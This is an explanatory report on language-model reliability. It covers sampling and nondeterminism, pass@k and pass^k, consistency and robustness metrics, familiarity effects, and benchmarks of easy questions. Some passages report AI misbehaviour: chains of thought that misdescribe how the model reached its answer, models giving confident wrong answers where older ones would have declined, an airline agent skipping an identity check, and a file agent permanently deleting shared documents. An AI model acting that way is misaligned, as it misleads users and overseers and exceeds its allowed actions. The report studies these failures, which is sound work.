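# How reliably language models handle simple and complex tasks, and what reasoning training changes

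## Language models, agents and the measurement of reliability

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Such models can answer questions, write software and, when given tools, carry out tasks such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds at a task it can do when someone repeats the task, rewords the request or slightly changes the setting. It differs from accuracy, which is the average share of attempts that succeed, and a system can be quite accurate but rather unreliable.

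Results reported in the second half of 2026 show models doing well on very hard problems but answering some easy ones unreliably. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI, 2026) reports ten results by the company's models, each of which, by the company's account, resolves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. In November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 current models on elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to succeed across repeated runs and close variants of a question. *Google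 DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the model that reached 92.4% as GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. The test was built from questions that at least one model had got wrong in a trial, so the scores may not represent performance on easy questions in general.

### How a model produces text, and why two runs differ

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

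p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the raw score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy case in which a customer-support system handling a refund request has four candidate next tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table gives their probabilities at three temperatures. The last column gives the chance that two separate runs draw the same token, which is the sum of the squared probabilities.

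| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask a question | Deny the request | Two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 76% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 47% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 32% |

Software called a decoder chooses each token. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable token, while a sampling decoder draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The decoder adds the token to the text, the model scores the vocabulary again, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. A different token early in the answer therefore changes the probabilities of all later tokens, and the answers can diverge in many ways. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible 20-token sequences from a vocabulary of 50,000.

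The random draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that returns the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. If the model, the text, the settings, the numerical conditions and the seed are all fixed, the sampled answer is the same every time. Users of a commercial service rarely control all of these.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but runs can still differ because of rounding. The sampling formula divides by the temperature, so in practice software treats zero as a special case and always picks the most likely token. But a computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 again leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers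 first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors, the chips that run most models, keep more digits than that, but the order of additions can still change the last ones. Higher numerical precision reduces the differences between runs but does not guarantee identical results, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

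The order of additions changes from one run to the next with the traffic on the server. To save time, a provider processes requests from several users together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains how the processor's routines split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. The resulting numerical differences are usually harmless, but they can change a user's answer when the two best tokens have almost the same score. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how a difference in the last digit can then swap the two tokens, after which the texts from the two runs diverge.

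### Chains of thought, agents and harnesses

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem step by step before it gives a final answer. The model predicts each token from the text before it, so the intermediate steps change the probabilities of the answer. Reasoning models are models trained with reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to write long chains of thought.

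The chain of reasoning is not a dependable record of how the model reached its answer. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that it can contain invented premises or invalid steps, or misdescribe the process behind the conclusion, and still end in a correct answer. They count a correct answer after an invalid chain as a failure of reasoning, though it would pass most benchmarks, which grade only the answer. The difference matters more when someone plans to reuse the method, because a lucky step may not work on the next problem.

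An agent is a language model that uses tools, step by step, to pursue a goal. The harness is the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions; Hydari and Iqbal call it an orchestration loop. In each round, the harness assembles a text from the user's goal, the conversation, any retrieved documents and a list of available tools, and the model writes a continuation. The harness parses this output into an action, such as a database query, and sends it to an outside system to execute. It then adds the result, called an observation, to the stored state and starts a new round.

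In a chat, a different token often changes the wording, but in this loop it can change the agent's next action. In the refund example, at temperature 1.0, about 19 of every 1,000 customers with an identical request get a denial as the agent's next move, while for 637 the agent looks up the order. The loop also adds variation unrelated to sampling, which a fixed seed cannot remove. A search may retrieve a different document, a tool may time out, or a database row may have changed. Replaying an agent's run exactly requires recording and freezing the retrieved material, the memory, the tool list and the tools' replies as well as the model's settings.

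A lot of this variation is harmless. Two runs of a coding agent may open different files in a different order and both fix the bug. For most users, the first thing to measure is therefore whether the runs succeed, and how often they all do.

### Accuracy, pass@k and pass^k

Accuracy, also written pass@1, is the chance that one attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all k succeed. Kelly and colleagues say their version of pass^k builds on work by Yao and colleagues, who published τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in 2024.

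To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs a task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number of successes, c. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The reasoning is simple counting. Imagine picking k of the n recorded runs at random. There are C(n, k) ways to do it. In C(n−c, k) of them every run is a failure, and in C(c, k) of them every run is a success. With ten runs, eight successes and k = 5, there are 252 possible selections. Only 56 contain nothing but successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. No selection of five can consist wholly of failures, because there were only two, so the estimate of pass@5 is 100%. The evaluator repeats this for each task and averages.

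Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power, instead of using the counting formula, overestimates pass^5 on average. For a task with a true success rate of 0.8, the true pass^5 is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If evaluators run the task five times and raise the observed rate to the fifth power, their estimates will average about 48%. Estimates from the counting formula average the correct 33%, although a single estimate from few runs is still noisy.

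Suppose we have two agents. Agent A has a 0.8 probability of succeeding each time it attempts any task, independent of its other attempts. Agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the other 20%.

| | Agent A (80% chance on every task) | Agent B (certain on 80% of tasks, hopeless on the rest) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 32.8% | 80% |

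If repeated runs are independent, any agent with an accuracy of 80% has a pass^5 between 32.8% and 80%. It is lower when failures are spread evenly across tasks and higher when they are concentrated in a few.

Agent B is easier to deploy for most work. One trial of each task shows which ones it cannot do, so the operator can send those to a person and let the agent handle the rest. Agent A has a one-in-five chance of failing any task, even if it completed the same request in a trial, so sending some tasks to a person does not make it more reliable on the others.

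Agent B's advantage depends on knowing in advance that a task belongs to the 20%, which is harder when users bring tasks nobody has tried before. Agent A is the better choice when results can be checked easily and reliably and a failed attempt does no damage. A mathematician with software that verifies proofs can let agent A try up to five times and will almost always get a valid proof, whereas agent B gains nothing from a second attempt. Pass@k is therefore the right measure for such work, but not for refunds and deletions, where the first attempt has already taken effect by the time anybody finds the mistake.

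Developers have begun to publish all-attempts scores. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's own figures as reported by IBTimes UK in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its accuracy over those runs could have been anywhere from 62.5%, if it failed the other questions every time, to 92.5%, if it missed each of them only once. A reader needs both the all-attempts score and the accuracy to know whether the model resembles agent A or agent B.

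### Four dimensions of reliability

Both pass measures record only whether runs succeed, not how an agent responds to a reworded request, whether its stated confidence is justified, or what damage a failure causes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a broader set of twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1. They group the metrics under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four dimensions that recur in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and industrial process control.

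Consistency concerns repeated runs under identical conditions. Its central metric is outcome consistency, which for a task with success rate p is

C_out = (2p − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from one gives (2p − 1)². A task on which the agent succeeds half the time scores 0, and a task on which it always succeeds, or always fails, scores 1. Agent A has p = 0.8 everywhere, so its outcome consistency is 0.6², or 0.36. Agent B has p equal to 1 or 0 on every task and scores a perfect 1.

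An agent that always fails therefore gets full marks, because the metric measures consistency separately from skill. Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times, and so few runs tend to make outcomes look more uniform than they really are. Agent A would score about 0.49 on average under that protocol, not 0.36. The published version of their paper also corrects a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, so older figures may differ.

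The consistency dimension also includes trajectory consistency, which compares the types and order of actions an agent takes in different runs, and resource consistency, which compares the resources those runs use. In the authors' example of inconsistent resource use, a data-analysis agent uses 1,000 tokens on a request one day and 50,000 on the identical request the next. Repeating the same actions helps when an auditor must follow the work, but it may be a nuisance in creative work, where a tool that returns the same ideas every time is of little use. The authors therefore let users leave out trajectory consistency.

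Robustness concerns changed conditions. For changes of wording the metric is

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc_0, 1)

where Acc_0 is the accuracy on the original instructions and Acc_para the accuracy on paraphrases with the same meaning. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when users say "end my plan" in place of "cancel my subscription" scores 0.9. Dividing by the original accuracy keeps a weaker but steadier agent from losing marks for its weakness. The researchers use the same ratio for faults in tools, such as a search that times out, and for changes in the environment, such as a database that returns its fields in a new order or writes dates in another format.

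Predictability concerns an agent's confidence in its own work. The summary metric is one minus the Brier score, a standard measure of the quality of probability forecasts:

P_brier = 1 − (1/T) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

In this formula, T is the number of tasks, c_i is the confidence the agent states for task i, and y_i is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. The metric rewards calibration, meaning that tasks with a stated confidence of 80% succeed about 80% of the time, and discrimination, meaning that confidence is higher on tasks that succeed than on those that fail. If agents A and B both state 80% for every task, they are perfectly calibrated but don't discriminate, and both score 0.84. If agent B could identify the tasks it fails, it could state 0% for those and 100% for the rest, and score 1. For agent A, no forecast made before a run can beat 0.84 on average, because the outcome depends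 on chance during the run. Inconsistency therefore limits how well anyone can predict success in advance. A confidence rating made after the run, which is what the researchers collect, can still do better if it reflects errors found in the finished work.

Safety has a narrow meaning in this framework: how often an agent breaks operating rules and how bad the consequences are. The score is

R_Saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm)

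where S_comp is the share of tasks without a violation, and S_harm is one minus the average severity among the tasks that have one. A second language model acts as judge and grades each violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, a procedure whose own reliability the authors list among their limitations.

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because serious violations are rare but cause severe harm, which an average hides. An agent that causes a catastrophe in one task out of a hundred and behaves properly in the rest has a safety score of 0.99. If its other three scores were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, their average would be 0.80, and including safety would raise it to 0.85 despite the catastrophe. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as a hard constraint, much as aviation authorities set a separate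 target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

The safety score has the same problem because it is an average. One violation of the worst grade in a hundred tasks gives a score of 0.99, and so do four violations of the mildest grade. An operator should look at frequency and severity separately, and at the worst individual cases, before being reassured by the product of the two.

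The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could, to remove sampling as a source of variation in the consistency scores. They acknowledge that agents running at higher temperatures may be less reliable than their figures suggest. Users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, so these ran on their providers' default settings. Comparing their consistency scores with those of other models therefore mixes the effect of the training with the effect of the decoding. The main finding, from 15 models released over about two years, is that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose a good deal.

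Engineers have long used a stricter definition of reliability, the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period and under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues do not apply this definition because it requires agreement on what counts as a failure, a known distribution of demands and a bounded set of conditions, none of which exist for an agent on the open web. They offer their metrics as a working substitute until the field can supply these. Pan and colleagues stay closer to the engineering tradition. They consider a claim of reliability valid only if it includes a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and they note that the evidence may no longer hold after a change to the model, the prompt or a tool.

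The disagreement is mostly about what to do first, since Rabanser's group also wants formal definitions eventually. It still matters in practice, because a consistency score of 0.9 on a benchmark describes only one version of a model, in one harness, on those tasks. A company cannot write that score into a contract as the failure rate for next month's work.

### Whether reliability is only accuracy under another name

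Rabanser and colleagues raise a possible objection to measuring reliability separately, which is that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable, so it is enough to make them more capable. An agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition, and it can truthfully state full confidence every time. The arithmetic for agent A gives the objection some support. If success were equally likely on every task, pass^5 would be the accuracy raised to the fifth power, and reporting it alongside the accuracy would add no information.

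Accuracy alone is not enough to judge how reliable an agent is. Two agents with 80% accuracy can have a pass^5, the chance of succeeding on all five attempts at a task, of 33% and 80%. They can also differ in how they handle rephrased requests, how well their confidence predicts success, how much they cost to run, and how much harm their failures cause. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that no sensible buyer would consider interchangeable despite their equal accuracy: one occasionally misnames a folder, and the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

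This reply weakens as accuracy rises, because there are fewer failures to distribute. The next table gives the range of pass^k possible at a given accuracy, again assuming independent runs. The lower figure is for an agent whose failures are spread evenly across tasks, like agent A's, and the upper figure is for one that fails on the same tasks in every run, like agent B.

| Accuracy | Possible pass^5 | Possible pass^100 |
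|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32.8% to 80% | about 0% to 80% |
| 95% | 77.4% to 95% | 0.6% to 95% |
| 99% | 95.1% to 99% | 36.6% to 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% to 99.9% | 90.5% to 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The authors concede that the difference disappears at 100%, but answer that models remain far from perfect on realistic agent work and that researchers keep writing harder tests. That answer is now weaker for some fixed tests. OpenAI claims 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on a cybersecurity test called ExploitBench. The answer holds up better for office work, if 62.5% on all five attempts is a fair indication. The right-hand column also matters because a business may run the same task a hundred times in a morning. At that volume, even 99% accuracy doesn't establish whether a task will usually get through every run without a failure.

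Even perfect accuracy on a test would not show that an agent is reliable. A score of 100% covers only the wordings and conditions tested, and the agent may still fail when a request is paraphrased. An agent can also reach the correct outcome through an improper process. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an airline's agent changes a booking as the caller asked but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The task counts as a success because the caller was the account holder, but someone who had guessed the reference could have changed the booking in the same way.

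## What makes a task simple or complex

A reliability score depends on which tasks are in the test, and test designers mean different things when they call a task hard. The table separates five meanings of "hard".

| Sense of difficulty | What it measures | Example of a hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | How often people get the task wrong, or how hard they rate it | A doctoral-level physics question |
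| Dependent steps | How many steps need the result of an earlier step | A long mathematical proof |
| Size | How much material the task contains, with the rules unchanged | Adding two 50-digit numbers |
| Unfamiliar form | How rarely the task or its answer appears in ordinary text | Sorting words into reverse alphabetical order |
| Unstated context | How much the answer relies on information missing from the request | "Give this customer the usual discount" |

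A simple task is one that nearly every adult does correctly in about a minute without special knowledge. A complex task needs many dependent steps or expert skill. Naming the judge who wrote a particular court ruling is not simple, because hardly anyone can do it from memory, but it takes only one step, so the number of steps does not make it complex.

Larger tasks often have more dependent steps, but not always. Converting 500 names to capital letters is a large task, but no name depends on another, so a mistake affects only one name. In a chain of 500 calculations that each use the previous result, one early mistake can make every later result wrong.

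In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied the size of a task while keeping the type of problem the same. They gave models a grammar, a list of rules for building strings of symbols, and asked whether it could produce a certain string. For example, if the rules turn S into A B, A into x, and B into y, then starting from S they can produce "x y" but not "y x". The researchers made the task bigger by adding rules or lengthening the string. Standard algorithms for this problem take time proportional to G × ℓ³, where G is the number of rules and ℓ is the length of the string. Doubling the number of rules therefore doubles the time, while doubling the length of the string multiplies it by eight. Most of the eight models they tested in spring 2025 did well on small grammars and short strings, but all eight, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, fell to nearly chance accuracy on the larger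 grammars.

### Three claims in the phrase "reliability gap"

The phrase "reliability gap" can stand for three different claims:

- Models sometimes fail tasks that people find trivial.
- How hard people find a task does not predict whether a model will fail it.
- Success falls as tasks get longer.

Each claim can be true without the others. The next table gives the success rates of three imaginary models, and only one claim is true of each model.

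| The only true claim | Trivial task | Moderate, short | Moderate, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models fail trivial tasks | 97% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Human difficulty does not predict failure | 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Success falls with length | 100% | 90% | 70% | 60% | 40% |

The model in the top row fails 3% of trivial tasks, but its failures follow human difficulty closely, and length makes no difference. The model in the bottom row never fails a trivial task, and people could guess fairly well where it will fail. In the middle row, human difficulty can be uninformative only among tasks that take some effort, because the model fails some of those tasks but never fails a trivial one.

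The claims also need different evidence. *Humanity's First Exam*, on which the best models fell short of 100% on elementary questions, supports the claim about trivial tasks. *The Unreasonable Benchmark* (Wang, 2026) likewise reports that routine, easy questions often expose weaknesses in models. But testing whether difficulty for humans predicts model failure requires questions of varying difficulty, not only easy ones. Testing the claim about length requires comparing shorter and longer tasks, as researchers do when they estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate.

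### Errors at every level of difficulty

The best-known study of human difficulty and model errors is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published in *Nature* in September 2024. The models they tested are now several generations old. The researchers used "reliable" in a broader sense than repeatable success, to mean that people can tell when to trust a model.

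The researchers tested three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, an open model from a scientific collaboration. The GPT models ranged from a small, early GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*. Each family included raw models and "shaped-up" ones, which developers had trained further to follow instructions or produce answers that people preferred.

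The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and data transformation, such as alphabetizing a list. Some of the science questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, and others from OpenBookQA, a much easier set, according to the code description for *llm-reliability* on ecosyste.ms. The researchers ranked the questions by how difficult people think they are. Their code includes a survey system that sent questions to participants and timed them. The researchers compared the models' correct answers, wrong answers and refusals across the range of difficulty.

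The models in the study made errors at every level of difficulty. Moros-Daval, who co-wrote the study, gives an example from addition in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (2025). Early models failed sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Newer models appeared able to add 50-digit numbers, which encouraged people to trust them, but the models could still get 3913 + 92 wrong. Moros-Daval calls this pattern "difficulty discordance".

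The study found that human difficulty did predict, to some extent, where the models failed, although that name suggests otherwise. In AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the study, Moros-Daval says that models tend to be less accurate on tasks that people consider difficult, but also make mistakes on simple ones. The study therefore supports the claim about trivial tasks much better than the claim that human difficulty is useless as a guide. Her co-author Fernando Martínez Plumed adds that newer models had improved mainly on the difficult tasks. This brought the success rates on easy and hard questions closer together, which made human difficulty a weaker guide.

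Older models often avoided questions they could not answer, whereas GPT-4 almost never did and gave a plausible wrong answer instead. Moros-Daval attributes part of this change to developers, who wanted models that rarely refused a request. Avoidance also did not become more common as questions got harder.

A wrong answer is worse than a refusal if the user doesn't notice the error. Engadget reports that volunteers who checked the models' answers typically accepted 10% to 40% of the wrong ones as correct, though they could also say they were not sure. At those rates, if a model gives 20 wrong answers in 100, people will miss two to eight of them.

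Several outside experts questioned how widely the findings apply. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia objects that anagrams, additions and geography are particularly hard for language models and that few people use them for these tasks. His colleague Josep Curto notes that the human participants were not experts. Kaltenbrunner's objection makes the error rates a limited guide to ordinary use, but the models still made mistakes on easy questions. Curto's point matters most for the checking experiment, since specialists might have caught more errors in their own field.

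### Human difficulty and reasoning models

The *Nature* study appeared about two weeks after OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid tried some of the paper's examples by hand on o1-preview, an early version of o1. He told Science Media Centre Spain that it did significantly better on those GPT-4 had failed.

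Zhou and colleagues published examples of failures by o1-preview, the smaller o1-mini and two other newer models. In one, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" when the answer was "yummy". The o1 models also spent between 50 and more than 140 seconds on several very hard questions, then gave wrong answers without indicating that they could not solve them. The researchers describe these examples as anecdotal. They show that such failures still happened, but a selection of failures cannot show how common they are or whether they had become rarer since GPT-4.

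Nobody appears to have repeated the full five-domain test on reasoning models. The nearest substitutes are two studies from 2026 that compare such models with people on other material. One of them, *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, used obfuscated code, which is deliberately made hard to read without changing what it does. The researchers ranked tasks by human accuracy and by model accuracy, then measured how well the rankings agreed using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.47 for reasoning models and close to zero for models trained only for coding or for following instructions.

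Human difficulty therefore predicted the reasoning models' failures, but only weakly. Even with a correlation of 0.47, one ranking accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other. The model whose failures best matched human difficulty was not the most accurate one. All of these were small open models, and the result may not hold for the largest current ones.

The other study, *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), examines how people and models infer the best explanation of some facts. The researchers ran a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, on 160 items at low and high reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. On the 52 items that people found hardest, high effort raised accuracy from 53.8% (28 correct answers) to 69.2% (36). On the easiest items, high effort did not beat low effort.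 This pattern is consistent with the idea that problems are hard for people partly because they need more thinking.

### Familiar tasks and familiar answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposes that familiarity explains much of what human difficulty does not about why models fail. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of internet text, a task known as autoregression. The paper argues that this training still affects the model when it does something else, such as solving an equation. The researchers predicted higher accuracy when the task is common in ordinary text and when the correct answer is probable text. They expected the wording of the input to matter too, though less.

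The prediction is surprising because it extends to tasks with only one correct answer, where probability should be irrelevant. A shift cipher, for instance, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding a shift of 12 takes the same steps as decoding a shift of 13, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

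The researchers found a similar contrast in arithmetic when they gave GPT-4 two calculations that a person with pen and paper would find about equally hard. The first was to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit and appears in many texts. GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4. The second was to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31. GPT-4 answered 457.6, but the correct result is 490.2.

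GPT-4 was more accurate when the correct answer was more probable, even when the task stayed the same. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence, but 53% of the time when it was an improbable one. It decoded a cipher correctly 51% of the time for probable answers and 13% of the time for improbable ones.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior odds, illustrates how this could happen. Suppose a model has partly decoded a message, and the letters so far favour the correct sentence over a more ordinary wrong one by 10 to 1. If the wrong sentence is 100 times more probable as ordinary text, the combined odds for the correct sentence are 10 × 1/100, or 1 to 10. If decoding every letter carefully raised the evidence to 10,000 to 1, the combined odds would favour the correct sentence by 100 to 1. A model does not literally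 do this calculation, but the example shows why working through the steps could help a lot without fully removing the influence of familiarity.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), the same group tested whether reasoning training had this effect on o1-preview. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared on the original tests. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters, a much rarer task, 99.9% of the time. It still used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version. The researchers then made some of the tests harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, the model sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, a difference that the near-perfect scores on easier lists had hidden.

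The probability of the answer still had a clear effect on accuracy. On the cipher task, o1-preview got 92% right when the answer was most probable and 47% when it was least probable, compared with 51% and 13% for GPT-4. It therefore made about 84% fewer errors than GPT-4 on the most probable answers, but only about 39% fewer on the least probable ones.

These experiments are good evidence that familiarity itself affects accuracy, because the researchers changed how familiar a task was but kept its steps the same. They do not show how large the effect is in current models, which have had much more reasoning training than o1-preview. The researchers also chose unusual material to provoke errors, so their accuracy figures are not estimates of accuracy on everyday requests.

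### A hard case from Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) seems at first to show current models doing worse on simple legal questions than on harder ones. The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 1,042 questions that legal experts had reviewed. None of the models had access to the internet or other tools. The researchers call the test a reliability benchmark, but it measures whether answers are correct, not whether repeated runs agree.

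For 682 of the questions, models had to write a short answer, and the researchers sorted these into three levels of complexity:

- Low complexity needed no advanced legal reasoning. Questions asked, for example, whether a legal rule exists or which judge decided a case.
- Medium complexity needed some understanding of what a law or ruling says, such as the difference between two legal concepts or the exceptions to a rule.
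- High complexity needed legal reasoning, such as resolving a conflict between rules or weighing competing rights.

Correctness peaked at medium complexity and, for nearly all models, was lowest at high complexity. It was lower at low complexity than at medium because some low-level questions depend on one exact fact. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.24 for identifying the deciding judge and 0.28 for saying whether a legal rule exists, the two lowest averages of any question type. The average was 0.51 for distinguishing legal concepts, a medium-level task. Weighing competing principles and rights averaged 0.43, higher than both of those low-level scores, even though it was a high-level task.

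The low-level questions were simple only in that they took few reasoning steps. Most adults, and probably many lawyers, could not say from memory which judge wrote a 2003 ruling of Colombia's Constitutional Court. A person with a legal database might find the name in a minute, but the models had to rely on what they had retained from training. The researchers based the levels on the kind of legal work involved, not on how often people answer correctly. The results therefore do not show models failing tasks that people find trivial.

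The familiarity account fits the results fairly well, although Manrique and colleagues did not test it. A general legal distinction appears in many texts, but the name of the judge who wrote a particular ruling may appear in only a few. Four of the ten hardest written questions asked for the exact article of the same recent law, Law 2220 of 2022. The hardest question asked who wrote a 2025 ruling, which was missing from the models' training data because it was issued after that data ended.

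Scoring may also explain part of the pattern. The researchers compared each answer with an expert's, and a longer answer has more chances to match part of it. They suggest this is one reason the long, open-ended cases scored higher on average than the short answers (0.475 against 0.364). The same effect could lower scores on questions that need only a name or an article number, because an answer that gets the name wrong contains little else that could earn credit.

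At least two of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions were hard because they asked about a specific resolution that the researchers had not included in the prompt. Only one of the 15 models got one of them right, and none got the other right. A more capable model might guess better, but the obvious remedy is to supply the document. Grouping these questions with difficult legal reasoning would hide the need for different solutions.

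### "Jagged" capability

People often call this uneven pattern of success "jagged". *Jagged Intelligence in the Enterprise*, a Salesforce paper, credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with coining the term "jagged intelligence". Salesforce, a business software company, uses the term for models that get record scores on difficult tests but occasionally fail at tasks most people can do. It distinguishes "top-line capability", or accuracy on increasingly difficult tasks, from consistent performance on simpler tasks that need no special training.

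To measure jaggedness, Salesforce published SIMPLE, a set of 225 reasoning questions. The company expected at least 10% of high school students to be able to solve each question with pen and paper in an hour, though it says most are easier. This standard is loose, since a question could qualify even if nine in ten students failed it. Salesforce found that early reasoning models such as o1 and o3-mini improved performance by about 30% but still made many mistakes. Those models are now old, and some of the questions they got wrong are ones that many adults would not find easy.

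One objection is that "jagged" describes only a mismatch with human expectations, not a defect in the model. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers instantly and cannot read a sentence, but nobody calls it jagged, because nobody expects it to read. McCoy and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should treat language models as a distinct type of system and not evaluate them as if they were people. If researchers ranked tasks by how familiar they are to the model instead of how hard they are for humans, some failures that seem random would look quite regular.

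Human performance is also a less reliable standard than it seems. The LessWrong post *studies of human error rate* cites research that found startlingly high error rates among people doing basic tasks, even with double checking. It criticizes discussions of AI for often omitting the comparison with people or assuming that people are perfect. A model that gets 3% of trivial questions wrong may be no more error-prone than a tired person, but only testing both under the same conditions would show whether that is true.

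The objection is right about where the word gets its meaning, but the mismatch still matters in practice. People who use their own sense of difficulty to decide which answers to check will tend to skip tasks they find easy, which a model may still get wrong. The model's record on similar tasks is a better guide, if the user has one.

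## How often current models get simple questions wrong

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google DeepMind published on 24 November 2026 on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, is the most direct recent measure of how models do on easy questions. It has 544 elementary questions, 316 with an image and 228 with text only. They form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One public question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. The correct answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue.

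Faisal reports that each model answered every question six times, with no system prompt, web search or code. Kelly and colleagues limited the test to single questions without tools so that the results would reflect the model and not its harness.

The main score, family pass^4, extends pass^k to a whole family. It is the chance that a model gets 16 answers in a row right, four on each of the family's four questions. A single mistake lowers the score sharply. If a model gets 23 of its 24 recorded answers in a family right, the standard counting formula gives the family a score of one third, because only five of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers to the missed question leave out the mistake. A second mistake, on another question in the same family, would lower the score to one ninth.

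The best five of the 18 models averaged 85.8% on family pass^4, although they solved every family when one success was enough. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right and scored 92.4% on families. The family scores were 80.5% for Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 18.6% for the weakest model. The low scores mostly reflect inconsistency, because all 12 models that Kelly and colleagues chart, including one that scored 18.6%, could solve at least 98.5% of the families at least once.

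GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are concentrated in a few families. If they were spread evenly, so that each answer had a 97.8% chance of being right, all 16 answers would be right only 70% of the time, compared with the actual 92.4%. In this respect the model is more like agent B, the imaginary agent that always fails the same tasks, than agent A, which can fail any task.

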